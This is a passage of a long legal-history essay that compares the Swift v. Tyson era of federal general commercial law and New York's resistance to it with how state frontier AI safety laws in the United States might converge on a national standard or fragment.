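# Swift v. Tyson and State AI Safety Laws: Convergence on a Federal Standard or Fragmentation

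## State law, federal law and what it means for laws to converge

In the United States, the federal government and the states both make law, often on the same subjects, and artificial intelligence is now one of them. If states write their own AI safety laws in the hope that a national standard will follow, the history of *Swift v. Tyson* may suggest what will happen. After the Supreme Court decided that case in 1842, federal judges applied their own version of judge-made law in many disputes, and state judges were expected to adopt it. Many did not, and the Court abandoned the approach in 1938. It is not obvious that this history predicts anything about AI law, and testing the analogy requires some basic knowledge of how state and federal law relate.

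### Fifty-one legal systems

The United States has fifty-one main lawmaking systems, one federal and one for each state, each with its own legislature, laws and courts. Most of the law that people meet in daily life is state law. State courts handle most cases about contracts, personal injuries, divorce, wills and crimes, according to U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal and State Courts* (2023) cites an estimate of about 400,000 cases a year in the federal courts and more than 100 million in the state courts.

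State and federal law each come in several forms. *Vertical Choice of Law*, a handout for law students (Gómez-Arostegui, 2026), lists four for the states: constitutions, statutes, regulations and common law. Statutes and common law matter most here. A statute is a law passed by a legislature. Common law is the body of rules that judges build up by deciding cases, with each decision guiding the next. Much of the law of contracts, injuries and property developed through such decisions.

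Statutes and common-law rules also change differently. A legislature changes a statute by passing another one, while a judge can change a common-law rule when deciding a case, often after reading how judges elsewhere handled the same problem. A common-law rule can therefore spread from state to state without any legislature voting on it.

### Who has the last word

A state's highest court is the final authority on what that state's law means. Federal judges, including the justices of the U.S. Supreme Court, must accept its reading of a state statute even if they think the reading is wrong. They can strike the statute down if it conflicts with the federal Constitution or a federal law, but they cannot give it a different meaning. When a federal case depends on a point of state law that no state court has settled, the federal judges may try to predict the answer or put the question to the state's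 highest court, a procedure called certification. Florida was the first state to set up a certification procedure, in 1960, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Legal Interactions Between Federal and State Courts*.

In a 1928 dissent, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes gave the classic explanation of why the U.S. Supreme Court should defer to state courts on state law. Part of the dissent appears in the Federal Judicial Center's *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (2020). Holmes observed that textbooks treated the common law as one body of rules and cited English, state and federal cases without distinction. He thought this single body of law was an illusion. In his view, law "does not exist without some definite authority behind it", and the authority behind Kentucky's common law is Kentucky. A state may make law through its legislature or its judges, and if outsiders could overrule its judges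 on that law, the state would no longer control it.

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes the Constitution, federal laws and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land", and state judges must apply them over any conflicting state law. The clause fixed a problem with the Articles of Confederation, which governed the country from 1781 to 1789 and left it unclear whether a federal act bound a state's courts before the state's legislature had put it into effect. For example, the 1783 peace treaty with Britain forbade obstacles to collecting pre-war debts, but nobody could be sure that it overrode state laws that hurt British creditors. James Madison complained that federal law was merely "recommendatory" for the states, as quoted in GPO's *Article VI* (2022), a chapter of the government's annotated Constitution.

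Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Courts can also find that preemption is implied because federal rules cover a subject so completely that they leave no room for state rules, because nobody could obey both at once, or because the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. In the 1940s the Supreme Court added a presumption that federal law leaves state law standing unless Congress clearly meant to displace it.

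*Federalism & Algorithms* (Rubenstein, 2025), a law review article on how federal and state governments share power over AI, bases the states' position on the point that only an actual federal law can preempt state law. States may therefore regulate AI until Congress acts.

Madison's word also describes the federal common law of the *Swift* period fairly well. Federal judges announced that law and applied it in their own courts, but Congress had not enacted it, and state judges were free to ignore it.

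### Why federal courts hear state-law disputes

Federal judges came to decide ordinary commercial disputes through diversity jurisdiction, which lets them hear a case that raises no question of federal law if the two sides come from different states. It was meant to protect outsiders, such as a merchant from Maine with a claim against a New Yorker, who might fear that a New York judge and jury would side with their neighbour. A federal court offered a more neutral forum. According to the Federal Judicial Center, Congress created this jurisdiction in 1789 for disputes over more than $500 and has raised the threshold several times since, most recently to $75,000 in 1996. State courts can hear the same cases, so the person suing often has a choice, and an out-of-state defendant sued in state court can often move the case to federal court.

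A neutral federal court must still decide which law to apply. Section 34 of the Judiciary Act of 1789 required federal courts to apply "the laws of the several States". Courts had to determine whether that phrase covered the decisions of state judges or only statutes and the like. In *Swift*, the Supreme Court held that it did not cover decisions on general commercial law. The Court overruled *Swift* in *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* (1938), reading the phrase to include those decisions, and federal courts hearing diversity cases have followed state common law ever since.

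### Uniformity between states and inside one state

A hypothetical dispute shows what was at stake. Dana, a violin dealer, pays a haulage company to carry a $200,000 instrument between two neighbouring states, East and West, and the company loses it. Small print on the back of her receipt limits the company's liability to $100. Neither state has a statute on the matter. East's highest court has long held that such terms bind the customer, and West's that they have no effect unless the customer signed them. Dana signed nothing. She and the company are citizens of different states, so she could sue in state or federal court. Suppose that she could do so in either state, and that each state's courts would apply their own rule.

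Horizontal uniformity means that the same rule applies across states. It is missing in Dana's case, since her claim is worth $100 in East and $200,000 in West. Vertical uniformity means that the state and federal courts within a state apply the same rule. Whether it exists in her case depends on which law the federal judges apply. Suppose that, if free to decide for themselves, they would agree with West that the small print is unenforceable.

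| What Dana recovers | State court in East | Federal court in East | State court in West | Federal court in West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal judges follow the courts of the state they sit in | $100 | $100 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Federal judges apply their own rule, and East's courts keep theirs | $100 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Federal judges apply their own rule, and East's courts adopt it | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

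The top row shows the law since *Erie*, which is consistent within each state but still differs between the two. The bottom row shows what supporters of a general commercial law hoped for, with law that is uniform within each state and between them. The middle row shows what happens if East's judges keep their own rule. The two federal courts agree with each other, but the result in East now depends on which court hears Dana's case. Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote the *Erie* opinion, was referring to this outcome when he complained that the pursuit of national uniformity had "prevented uniformity in the administration of the law of the State".

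The top row has critics too. In a 2011 article excerpted by the Federal Judicial Center, the law professor Suzanna Sherry argued that *Erie* only moved the problem, because litigants who used to choose between state and federal courts now choose between states. Her objection is fair in Dana's case, since $199,900 still depends on where Dana sues.

### Three ways for laws to match

Laws converge when separate lawmakers come to apply the same rule in practice, even if their texts differ. People use "convergence" in at least three senses, so a claim that state AI laws are converging may be true in one sense and false in another.

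The simplest form of convergence is for two legislatures to pass the same text, which anyone can check by comparing the statutes. But courts can interpret the same words differently. If East and West both require AI companies to report serious incidents "promptly", East's highest court might decide that this means within a day, and West's that it means within a month.

States can enact identical statutes and still interpret them differently, and uniform interpretation is harder for them to achieve than for the federal government. When courts disagree about a federal statute, the U.S. Supreme Court can pick one reading for the whole country, although it has recently taken only about 50 to 80 cases a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. No court can do the same for two matching state statutes. Each state's courts have the final say on that state's statute, so a disagreement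 can last as long as both states' courts stand by their views. Courts can also come to agree without any shared text. Judges in different states may settle on the same common-law rule by reading one another's opinions, which is the kind of convergence that *Swift* was supposed to bring.

In the last sense of convergence, companies behave the same way in every state. Suppose East requires incident reports within ten days and West within thirty. A company that operates in both may decide that one procedure is cheaper than two and report everywhere within ten days. West's residents then benefit from East's deadline, even though West's legislature never adopted it.

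This kind of convergence may arrive soonest, because it requires no votes or court rulings, but it is also the easiest to lose. West cannot punish the company for reporting on day twenty, a competitor may choose to take the full thirty days, and if East repeals its law, the common practice may end too. This convergence is impossible where one state requires what another forbids. Practice can also differ when two states have the same law but only one enforces it.

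Rubenstein doubts that convergence is desirable, at least for now. He sees the appeal of a single national policy on AI, but choosing one requires agreement about its purpose, and he thinks the country is far from that. He values disagreement among the states as a source of experiment and as a check on any one institution's control over the technology. The argument is serious, and it is strongest on questions where states want different things. It is weaker as a defense of making a company report the same incident to three states on three slightly different forms.

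### AI law in December 2026

Three states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups their contents under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has passed no equivalent statute. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills, none of which would preempt stronger state laws. The White House has acted separately from Congress. President Trump warned states in late 2025 not to regulate AI, but six months later they were increasingly disregarding him, according to *Trump tried to block state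 AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Two differences from the *Swift* period

*Swift* concerned judge-made law, whereas the AI safety laws are statutes. Justice Joseph Story's opinion in *Swift* held that court decisions are "only evidence of what the laws are". On that view, judges in every state are trying to find the same law, and a well-reasoned federal decision gives a state judge grounds to rule differently in the next case. Legislators, by contrast, make law by bargaining over a text and voting on it, and the text does not change until they vote again. A judge in West must therefore apply West's AI statute even if she thinks East's is better.

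Story also read section 34 as requiring federal courts to follow state statutes, as interpreted by the state's own courts. A federal judge hearing a diversity case in 1850 would have had to follow a state AI safety law, just as a judge would today. These laws therefore have no direct counterpart to the split between state and federal courts in the middle row of Dana's table, though they may lack horizontal uniformity, meaning uniformity from one state to another.

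The other difference is that under *Swift* there was already a federal rule to follow. A state judge in 1880 who wanted to adopt the national view of a commercial question could often find it in the published decisions of the federal courts. No national standard on AI safety exists yet, so a state legislator in 2026 who wants to match one has only bills that may never pass and the statutes of a few other states to work from. For now, the states can converge on one another's laws or on a guess about what Congress will eventually do. If Congress does legislate, it can make the states follow its law, which federal judges could not do under *Swift*.

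## How Swift v. Tyson was meant to produce one commercial law

*Swift v. Tyson* began when Nathaniel Norton and Jairus Keith sold land in Maine to George Tyson of New York, who covered part of the price with a promise to pay about $1,540 in six months. Norton passed the promise on to John Swift, a Maine man to whom he already owed money. When Swift tried to collect, Tyson refused, saying that the sale was a fraud and that Norton and Keith had never owned the land. Swift sued him in the federal court in New York under its diversity jurisdiction.

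### Bills of exchange and old debts

Tyson's promise was a bill of exchange, a written order from one person directing a second to pay a third. Norton and Keith wrote the bill in Portland on May 1, 1836, directing Tyson to pay Norton. Tyson accepted it in New York, which made him liable for the money, and Norton then endorsed it (signed it over) to Swift. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's report of the case, Norton and Keith had defaulted on a note, and Swift had paid the Maine Bank what they owed on it. Swift took this bill and another for the same amount in payment of that debt.

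Merchants used such bills as a substitute for money. Suppose a cotton broker in New Orleans holds a bill that a New York mill has accepted as payment for cotton. He can use it to pay a shipper, who can use it to pay a shipbuilder, all before the mill has paid anyone. But if the mill could refuse to pay the shipbuilder because the cotton was rotten, the shipbuilder would have to investigate a sale he had no part in or demand a discount on the bill.

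The law therefore protected a bona fide holder, someone who took a bill before it was due, gave something of value for it and knew of no problem with the original deal. Such a holder could collect even if that deal was a swindle. Justice Story thought this rule too well established to need any authority.

Swift had taken the bill before it was due and knew nothing of the alleged fraud, so the case depended on whether he had given value for it. He had given no cash or goods and had only cancelled an old debt. If that did not count as value, Tyson could raise the fraud against him just as he could have against Norton. Tyson's side had some merit, because a creditor who takes a worthless bill for an old debt is arguably no worse off than before, whereas Tyson would be paying for land he never got.

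Story answered that a creditor who can safely accept a bill for an old debt can give the debtor more time, and the debtor can use the bill as if it were cash. Otherwise the debtor might have to sell the bill to a stranger, "often at a ruinous discount", and pay the creditor from the proceeds. Banks also constantly took new notes to renew or secure old loans. Story guessed that such dealings made up more than half of all bank transactions in the country.

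New York's courts had gone back and forth on whether an old debt counted as value. In the earliest case Story discussed, the state's supreme court, which was not its highest court, treated it as value. James Kent, then the state's chancellor, took the same view in *Bay v. Coddington*. The highest court, the Court for the Correction of Errors, upheld Kent's ruling, but its members disagreed about old debts. The state supreme court then held for some years that an old debt was not enough, but two more recent decisions cast doubt on that position. Story concluded that New York might have no settled rule.

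Story could have stopped there and decided the case as an open question of New York law. Instead he assumed for the sake of argument that New York had settled the point against Swift, and asked whether a federal court would then have to follow it. The case is famous for his answer.

### Local law and general law

Story did not count court decisions among the "laws" that section 34 told federal courts to apply, because courts often re-examine and reverse them. But federal judges still had to follow a state's statutes, its courts' readings of those statutes, its long-established local customs, and its rules about land. Story called these matters "strictly local".

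Federal courts still had to follow state courts on some unwritten law after *Swift*, as Young (2013) shows in *A General Defense of Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins*. Law students sometimes learn, mistakenly, that the case separated written law from unwritten law. Fifteen years before *Swift*, when Story was already on the Court, the Supreme Court had held that it must follow state courts on unwritten rules about leaving property by will. A New York decision could therefore bind a federal judge on who inherited a farm, but not on who had to pay a bill of exchange.

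Story explained that New York's judges had relied on general principles of commercial law, not on any New York statute or custom, and that federal judges could reason from those principles equally well. On such questions, he wrote, state courts "perform the like functions as ourselves". He said federal courts would respect state decisions on these questions but were not bound by them.

The general principles came from the law merchant, a body of rules based on the customs of traders, which courts in many countries enforced. Story quoted Cicero's line, which the English judge Lord Mansfield had used before him, that there will not be one law at Rome and another at Athens. He looked for the rule on old debts in English decisions, an English textbook and the courts of Connecticut and Massachusetts. He said that English courts had consistently treated an old debt as value. He found that this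 view seemed "generally, but not universally, to prevail" in American courts, so he knew that the single law he was describing was not quite uniform.

States could also leave the shared system. Nelson's *A critical guide to Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins* explains that a state legislature that disliked the federal courts' view of a general question could override it by statute, as long as the matter lay within the state's power. Young quotes two legal historians, Randall Bridwell and Ralph Whitten, who thought that states seldom went far in doing so because it would have been "commercial suicide".

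### How a federal ruling could spread

A merchant who lost in New York's highest court on a question like Swift's generally could not appeal to the U.S. Supreme Court. Any uniformity therefore depended on state judges finding the Court's opinions persuasive, or at least seeing an advantage in agreeing with them.

Chief Justice John Marshall had described the process in an 1817 letter to Senator Dudley Chase. The letter supported a bill to give the Supreme Court a permanent reporter to publish its decisions. Marshall wrote that independent courts ruling on the same subject could come to agree only if each knew the other's judgments and respected the reasons for them. He wanted the "judicial opinions of all parts of the Union" to be the same, especially on great commercial questions.

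The 1822 Pennsylvania case *Waln v. Thompson* shows how a willing state judge might respond. Justice Tilghman said that the Supreme Court's decisions did not bind his court on such a question. But he wanted commercial law to be uniform across the country, so he would prefer those decisions to any foreign court's unless he was well satisfied that they were wrong.

Trade, as well as respect, motivated state judges. Hurst (2012), in *De Facto Supremacy*, argues that before the Civil War they wanted their commercial rules to match those of the places their merchants traded with, since matching rules made trade easier. They therefore tried to pick the rules that other courts would pick, and once a few important courts had adopted a rule, the rest had reason to join them. Hurst thinks the Supreme Court had the most influence because state judges expected one another to follow it, and that this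 expectation was largely self-fulfilling. Some state courts even overruled their own precedents and cited a Supreme Court decision as the reason.

A legislature drafting an AI law could also behave this way, by copying whichever bill it expected other states to pass. But Hurst's account shows a weakness in this mechanism. New York's courts were so influential that they could nearly create a uniform rule by themselves. New York, whose decisions Story declined to follow, was therefore also the state best placed to keep a rival rule alive.

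In Swift itself, Justice John Catron considered whether state courts would follow the Supreme Court. He agreed that Swift should win but objected to Story's statement that a bill taken as security for an old debt, and not only one taken in payment of it, gave the holder full protection. Nobody had argued that point, and Catron had first seen it the evening before. Respected state courts had held the opposite, he wrote, and they were unlikely to yield to "a mere expression of opinion" from the Supreme Court. But he thought that if a case ever raised the question properly, the Court's decision would probably settle it, and ought to.

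Catron thus expected state courts to follow a ruling but not a passing remark. He was too hopeful about New York, where in 1843 the highest court rejected even the rule on payment.

### What Story wanted

Story wrote that commercial law was in great measure the law of the whole commercial world, that federal judges could state it for themselves, and that bills should circulate as widely as practicable. He wrote nothing about state courts changing their decisions. His statements can be read as a plan for national uniformity, but a judge who simply believed there was one right answer and wanted to give it could also have made them.

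The argument that Story meant *Swift* to produce one commercial law relies largely on the rest of his career. Waterman (1933), in *The Nationalism of Swift v. Tyson*, points out that Story had favoured federal power for decades. When President Madison appointed him in 1811, Story belonged to Jefferson's party, whose leaders generally distrusted federal judges. But two years later he held that federal courts could punish certain crimes that no federal statute had defined. In 1816 he wrote that Congress had a duty to give the federal courts all the judicial power that the Constitution allowed. Waterman concludes that in *Swift* Story "seems to have intended" to build up a body of commercial law that did not depend on state decisions, in a field where Congress could not legislate. The Federal Judicial Center also reports that scholars have suggested the decision was motivated by a hope for uniform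 commercial law and a wish for a stronger federal judiciary.

Other explanations are less flattering. John Chipman Gray, whom Waterman cites, attributed the decision partly to Story's vanity and his work on a book about bills of exchange. In later criticism summarised by Hurst, Grant Gilmore called the opinion a "masterpiece of disingenuousness", and Morton Horwitz argued that Story wanted to create an exclusive federal forum for commercial disputes.

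Horwitz's view describes a different goal, which is to give merchants a reliable federal forum. That goal does not require state judges to agree with federal ones, as long as the merchants it is meant to serve can reach the court that applies the better rule. If this was Story's aim, the later disagreement between state and federal courts was less of a failure than it looks. The opinion alone does not settle which aim he had, and he could easily have had both.

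Congress may also have wanted a uniform law since 1789, in which case Story was only carrying out its wishes. That depends on the original meaning of section 34, which scholars have read in several ways.

In 1923 the historian Charles Warren published an early draft of the section that mentioned both the states' statutes and their "unwritten or common law". He thought the final wording was a shorter way of saying the same thing. He concluded that Congress wanted federal courts to follow each state's law, including judge-made rules, and that *Swift* had been wrong from the start. Justice Brandeis relied on Warren in *Erie*. But legislators may revise a draft either to tidy it up or to change its meaning, and the draft doesn't show which they did here. Nelson considers Brandeis's historical argument wrong.

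Wilfred Ritz proposed nearly the opposite in a 1990 book. He thought "the several states" meant the states as a group, so the section might have required federal courts to apply American law in general rather than English law. Suzanna Sherry goes further and argues that Congress wanted federal judges to develop their own common law. Of the competing readings, hers most strongly supports the idea that Congress wanted one national law.

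Young's objections to this reading are convincing. The Constitution has "the People of the several States" choose the House of Representatives, and nobody thinks this requires a single national election. Young also quotes Nelson, who knows of no persuasive evidence that any lawyer or judge in the early republic read section 34 as Ritz did. Ritz himself preferred yet another reading, that section 34 covered only criminal trials.

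Nelson's account fits the evidence better. Lawyers in 1789 already distinguished local law from general law and did not equate unwritten law with judicial decisions, so Story was continuing an existing practice. Nelson also finds that written federal law neither compelled Brandeis's conclusion nor ruled it out. Congress therefore probably gave no instruction about uniformity, though judges hoped for it and some worked for it.

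### How much law the courts already shared

The hope was reasonable, because by 1842 state and federal courts had shared a commercial law for decades. The best-known evidence comes from marine insurance cases. In a 1984 study of these cases, William Fletcher found that state courts seldom departed from the general law. Even when they disagreed, according to a passage Young quotes, they saw themselves as engaged in a "joint endeavor" with other courts. They usually followed the Supreme Court but said plainly that they did not have to.

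Tony Freyer's *Harmony and Dissonance* (1981), which Young also draws on, supports this picture for commercial law more broadly. Lawyers before the Civil War accepted that unwritten commercial principles were law, and state and federal judges each had independent authority to develop them. They argued about whether merchants' practice or court precedents were the better guide to those principles. Freyer also covers the later nineteenth century, when federal courts began to impose general law on subjects that the states regarded as their own.

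Hurst traces how state courts received one Supreme Court decision, *Coolidge v. Payson* (1817). The Court held that a letter promising to accept a future bill could count as accepting it if someone had relied on the letter. Marshall wrote that merchants needed the question to be "at rest", and several state courts treated it as settled. Kentucky's highest court called the point well settled in 1834, and Louisiana's supreme court said in 1840 that *Coolidge* had settled it for America. In 1846, four years after *Swift*, Massachusetts's highest court described the rule as a settled principle of American mercantile law.

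These findings indicate that uniformity was achievable, at least for a time. Hurst calls Brandeis's complaint that state courts had prevented uniformity "simply wrong" for the period before the Civil War. He also cites a 1949 article by Arthur John Keeffe and colleagues, who sampled cases decided after *Swift* and concluded that the decision had substantially promoted uniformity.

But the strongest evidence comes from subjects on which courts could most easily agree. By Fletcher's account, marine insurance produced the most uniform commercial law of the time, so other subjects were presumably less uniform. English and American courts already took much the same view on the question in *Coolidge*, so a state judge who cited the Supreme Court may have been following a shared English tradition as much as the Court itself. The cases in which state courts overruled themselves are better evidence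 of the Supreme Court's influence, because those judges had to abandon rules their courts had already adopted.

State and federal commercial law were already becoming uniform before *Swift*, and Hurst concludes that the decision did not change how that happened. State judges had been borrowing from the Supreme Court for years, and Story's opinion gave them no new reason to do so.

State courts could borrow selectively from the U.S. Supreme Court, as New York's did with *Coolidge*. New York's highest court relied on *Coolidge* in 1830 for the rule about promises to accept a bill. But *Coolidge* had also held that an old debt counts as value, the point at issue in *Swift*. The state's supreme court cited *Coolidge* again in 1834, in *Ontario Bank v. Worthington*, yet Story listed that case among the decisions holding that an old debt was not enough. The latest New York cases seemed to be moving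 back towards the U.S. Supreme Court's view, but in 1842 the state's judges still had not settled on it, though they had been free to adopt it for twenty-five years.

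## Why state courts kept their own rules

A year after *Swift*, New York's highest court rejected its rule in *Stalker v. McDonald* (1843), holding that an old debt did not count as value by itself. The state's courts made exceptions to that position over the next few decades but did not abandon it.

### New York's answer to *Swift*

In *Stalker*, Chancellor Reuben Walworth reaffirmed *Bay v. Coddington*. Story had read Kent's opinion in that case as support for his own view, but the courts that rejected *Swift* regularly cited the case against him.

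In a note to a later edition of his *Commentaries*, a leading legal textbook, Kent mentioned Walworth's opinion and Story's continued defence of *Swift*, and wrote that he was "inclined to concur" with *Swift* as "the plainer and better doctrine". Justice John Marshall Harlan quoted the note in the U.S. Supreme Court's *R.R. Co. v. Nat'l Bank* (1880), known in full as *Brooklyn City and Newtown Railroad v. National Bank*. New York kept its rule even though Kent, whose opinion it treated as the source of that rule, had come to favour the federal view.

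The New York Supreme Court's 1862 decision in *Cardwell v. Hicks* shows how the federal and New York rules differed in practice. Cardwell took a note for $517.50 from Wirgman, who owed him about $250. In exchange, he cancelled the debt and paid the rest in cash. Hicks, who was liable on the note, said it originated in fraud. Under the federal rule, Cardwell could collect the full amount even if Hicks was right. Two of the three New York judges held that, if there had been fraud, Cardwell could collect only the roughly $267 he had paid in cash.

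Justice Leonard, who wrote for the two, relied on precedent but also argued that Cardwell would be no worse off if he lost than before he took the note, because Wirgman would still owe him the $250, while Hicks would have to pay for someone else's fraud if he lost. In 1880 Harlan answered that the holder of a note usually takes on a new duty to present it for payment when it falls due and to notify the endorsers if nobody pays. Justice Joseph Bradley joined Harlan in the majority for the federal rule but did not think this duty was the main point, since in his view the old debt was reason enough.

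The third judge in *Cardwell*, Justice Ingraham, would have let Cardwell collect everything. He pointed to *Youngs v. Lee*, in which the Court of Appeals, by then the state's highest court, had protected a creditor who gave up a note not yet due. Another branch of his own court had since extended that protection to overdue notes. Leonard replied that the Court of Appeals had made an exception without overruling anything. He added that twenty years of decisions had not fully ended the controversy between *Swift* and *Stalker*.

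New York's judges grew more certain after that. In 1865 the court in *Crandall v. Vickery* called *Stalker* settled law from which the state's courts had never departed. In *Grocers' Bank v. Buffalo & Penfield* in 1877, Judge Rapallo of the New York Court of Appeals acknowledged that *Swift* was high authority for the opposite view, but said that "in this State that doctrine does not prevail". He still protected the creditor, because the signer had lent his credit as a favour and had not limited how the note could be used.

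The railroad case came three years later. In May 1873 the Brooklyn City and Newtown Railroad signed a note for $5,000 and gave it to two Wall Street brokers to sell on its behalf. The brokers instead pledged it to a bank as security for their own loan. They then agreed that the bank could hold all their collateral against all their debts, including a separate $10,000 loan it had already made. Other collateral covered the loan for which they had pledged the note, but the brokers became insolvent and the bank was still short on the $10,000 loan.

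The bank sued twice on the same note, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account of the facts. In a New York court it sued the endorsers, a firm made up of the railroad's president and its financial agent, and won $601, which was about what the railroad owed the brokers. In federal court it sued the railroad and won $5,136.68. The defendants were different, so the comparison is imperfect. But Harlan admitted that New York's law would have changed the result in the federal case, and he refused to apply it.

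The bank and the railroad were both from New York, but the bank could use the federal courts because it had a federal charter, so the conflict affected even a local deal. New York's courts yielded only after the legislature passed a statute, and according to *Broderick Bascom Rope Co. v. Margaret McGrath*, they at first refused to read even the statute as a change.

### How far the federal rule persuaded other states

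In his 1880 opinion, Harlan saw no substantial conflict left among the states over paper taken in payment of an old debt, as in *Swift*. That was a generous description of New York, given *Cardwell*, but other states do seem to have agreed. The Illinois Supreme Court, for example, protected a holder of this kind in *Conkling v. Vail* (1863).

Courts still disagreed about paper taken only as security for an old debt, with nothing else given in return. Justice Nathan Clifford, writing separately in 1880, cited decisions from Massachusetts, Vermont, New Jersey, Maryland, Ohio and Connecticut in favour of the federal rule. He named New York and Pennsylvania as the states he most wanted to adopt it. Alabama's courts had apparently rejected it too, since a debtor had relied on one of their decisions in another recent case.

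That makes six states to three, but Clifford was arguing for the federal rule and did not claim to have counted every state. He also cited most of his cases for a statement that covered both payment and security, so some of those courts may have decided only the easier point.

Clifford thought that the previous thirty years had brought "much progress" towards uniformity, and he had a good example. An English court had held that a buyer of a bill lost his protection if the circumstances should have made him suspicious. Several American states copied this rule. The English courts dropped it after twelve years and again asked only whether the buyer had been honest. The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the restored rule, and New York's highest court had also adopted it by 1880.

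New York's courts could therefore change their position on a closely related question. It is harder to say whether English or federal courts persuaded them, because both had taken the same view. Clifford's list has the same problem. Story had already found support in Connecticut and Massachusetts before he decided *Swift*, so those two states are poor evidence that *Swift* persuaded anyone. Hurst's examples of state courts overruling themselves are stronger evidence. Bellia, in *General law in federal court*, adds that state courts that followed federal rulings said they did so because they agreed or as a courtesy, and did not think they had to.

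The federal courts were also slow to clarify their own position. In *Prentice et al. v. Zane* (1846), a federal judge in western Virginia "explained" *Swift* and declined to protect someone who had taken a note only as security for an old debt. In a later case, *Goodman v. Simonds*, the justices relied on special facts to avoid a dissent, though Clifford reported that six of them agreed with Story. The 1880 decision was the kind of clear ruling that Catron had expected state courts to accept, but New York still kept its rule.

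New York's judges knew that their rule differed from the one English and federal courts followed, and they were willing to keep it. They discussed *Swift* by name, and Rapallo even referred readers to a Maryland opinion that reviewed the leading cases on both sides. Clifford pointed out that no English court had given New York's rule any support in sixty years.

### No court above both

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the $5,136.68 judgment in one of the bank's two lawsuits. It left the $601 judgment in the other alone because it could not review state courts on commercial law. The next creditor to sue in a New York court would therefore still have faced New York's rule.

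State judges below the top court had even less freedom to follow *Swift*. Leonard wrote in *Cardwell* that the outcome followed unless the court wholly disregarded *stare decisis*, the principle that courts stand by earlier decisions. That principle helps make the law uniform within a state, but here it made the law less uniform between states, because once New York's highest court had taken its unusual position, that position bound every judge beneath it. A lower-court judge who found Story more convincing than Walworth could look for an exception, as Ingraham did, but could not adopt Story's rule.

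In 1873, Street's *Is There a General Commercial Law Administered by the Courts* described an "unfortunate conflict of decisions" on some of the most important commercial questions. Street thought that states had begun to settle these questions by statute partly because there was no tribunal to refer them to.

### What one state gained by switching

A state court had reasons to keep its own rule. Merchants and lawyers had planned around it, lower courts had applied it for years, and the judges might think it fairer, as Leonard did. Adopting the federal rule offered the convenience of matching the law of the places where the state's merchants did business, but how much convenience depended on how many of those places already followed the federal rule.

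A simple model makes the trade-off easier to see. Let *G* be what a state would gain each year from uniformity if all its dealings were already under the federal rule. Let *s* be the share of its dealings that actually are, and *C* the yearly cost of dropping its own rule. The state switches only if

*s* × *G* > *C*

Suppose *G* is $10 million and *C* is $4 million for each of three imaginary states. A state then switches only if more than 40% of its dealings are already under the federal rule. The numbers here and in the table are invented.

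| State | Share under the federal rule now | Gain from switching now | Share if both other states switched | Gain from switching then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port | 60% | $6 million | 80% | $8 million |
| Inland | 35% | $3.5 million | 60% | $6 million |
| Centre | 20% | $2 million | 30% | $3 million |

Port switches at once. Inland would switch if both of the others did, but it loses by switching before then. Centre never switches, because most of its dealings are between its own residents, and its own rule already covers those.

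Centre's refusal to switch can also keep Inland from switching. Suppose Inland trades mainly with Centre, so Port's switch raises Inland's share only from 35% to 38%. Inland would then gain $3.8 million from switching, still less than the $4 million cost. Convergence stops after one state, even though Inland would have switched if all the others had.

New York looks like Centre. It was large, its merchants traded heavily with one another, and its courts had influence elsewhere. Clifford seems to have understood this when he wrote that uniformity needed only a few more state courts to agree, above all those of New York and Pennsylvania.

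But the model explains New York's neighbours less well. New Jersey and Connecticut presumably traded heavily with New York, so they had good reason to match its rule, yet Clifford listed both on the federal side. Connecticut had taken that position before *Swift*, and switching to New York's rule would have been burdensome. New Jersey is harder to explain. Perhaps its judges just thought the federal rule was better.

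Judges also don't usually write as if they were adding up gains and losses. Leonard's opinion in *Cardwell* is about precedent and fairness and does not mention trade with other states. Precedent and fairness can both go into *C*, but nobody can measure them, so the model is more useful for showing why a holdout might be stable than for predicting which state will hold out.

### From the law of merchants to the law of New York

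Story's method worked only if state judges thought they were looking for the same law he was. Over the following decades, fewer and fewer of them did. Rapallo treated the question as one for each state to answer for itself when he said that *Swift* did not prevail "in this State." Tilghman, in Pennsylvania in 1822, had instead asked what would keep commercial law the same across the country.

Bellia traces the change partly to disputes about which state's law governed a contract. An Ohio judge might hear a case about a note signed and payable in New York. If the law merchant is one body of law, the judge can read the English, federal and state decisions and choose the best answer. If each state has its own version, the judge has to find out what New York's highest court has decided. By about 1900 most state courts took the second approach in commercial law as well as other common law, and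 they came to treat even the question in *Swift* as a matter of local law.

This damaged Story's plan more than an ordinary disagreement would have. A state judge who thinks a federal opinion is wrong may be persuaded by a better one, but a judge trying to find New York's law has no reason to be, because the federal opinion isn't about New York's law.

Street made a version of this argument in 1873. He called a general commercial law independent of the states "a purely American idea", and asked which legislature could change it and which court had the last word on it. He said an English court hearing a dispute about a contract made and performed in Philadelphia would apply Pennsylvania law, while a federal court sitting in Pennsylvania might not. Harlan answered in 1880 with an analogy to the laws of war. If a state court gave its view of those laws, he argued, nobody would say that federal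 judges in that state had to accept it. The analogy helps only if the content of commercial law, like that of the laws of war, does not depend on any one state, which the state courts had come to doubt.

States also made commercial law local by legislating. Bellia quotes one account in which statutes "grew and increased like weeds", and every state had at least one on commercial paper. Federal courts generally followed these statutes, as *Swift* required, but there were exceptions. In the 1850s, in *Watson v. Tarpley*, the Supreme Court said that a Mississippi law could not delay a federal lawsuit on a bill that someone had refused to accept. Street argued that this statement lacked precedent and was unnecessary, but Clifford cited the case with approval in 1880.

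### General law without a boundary

While the states were making commercial law more local, the federal courts were applying general law to more subjects. In an early example, the negligence case *Chicago v. Robbins* (1862), the Supreme Court said it respected state decisions on common-law questions but did not consider itself bound by them. Three later cases extended the idea further.

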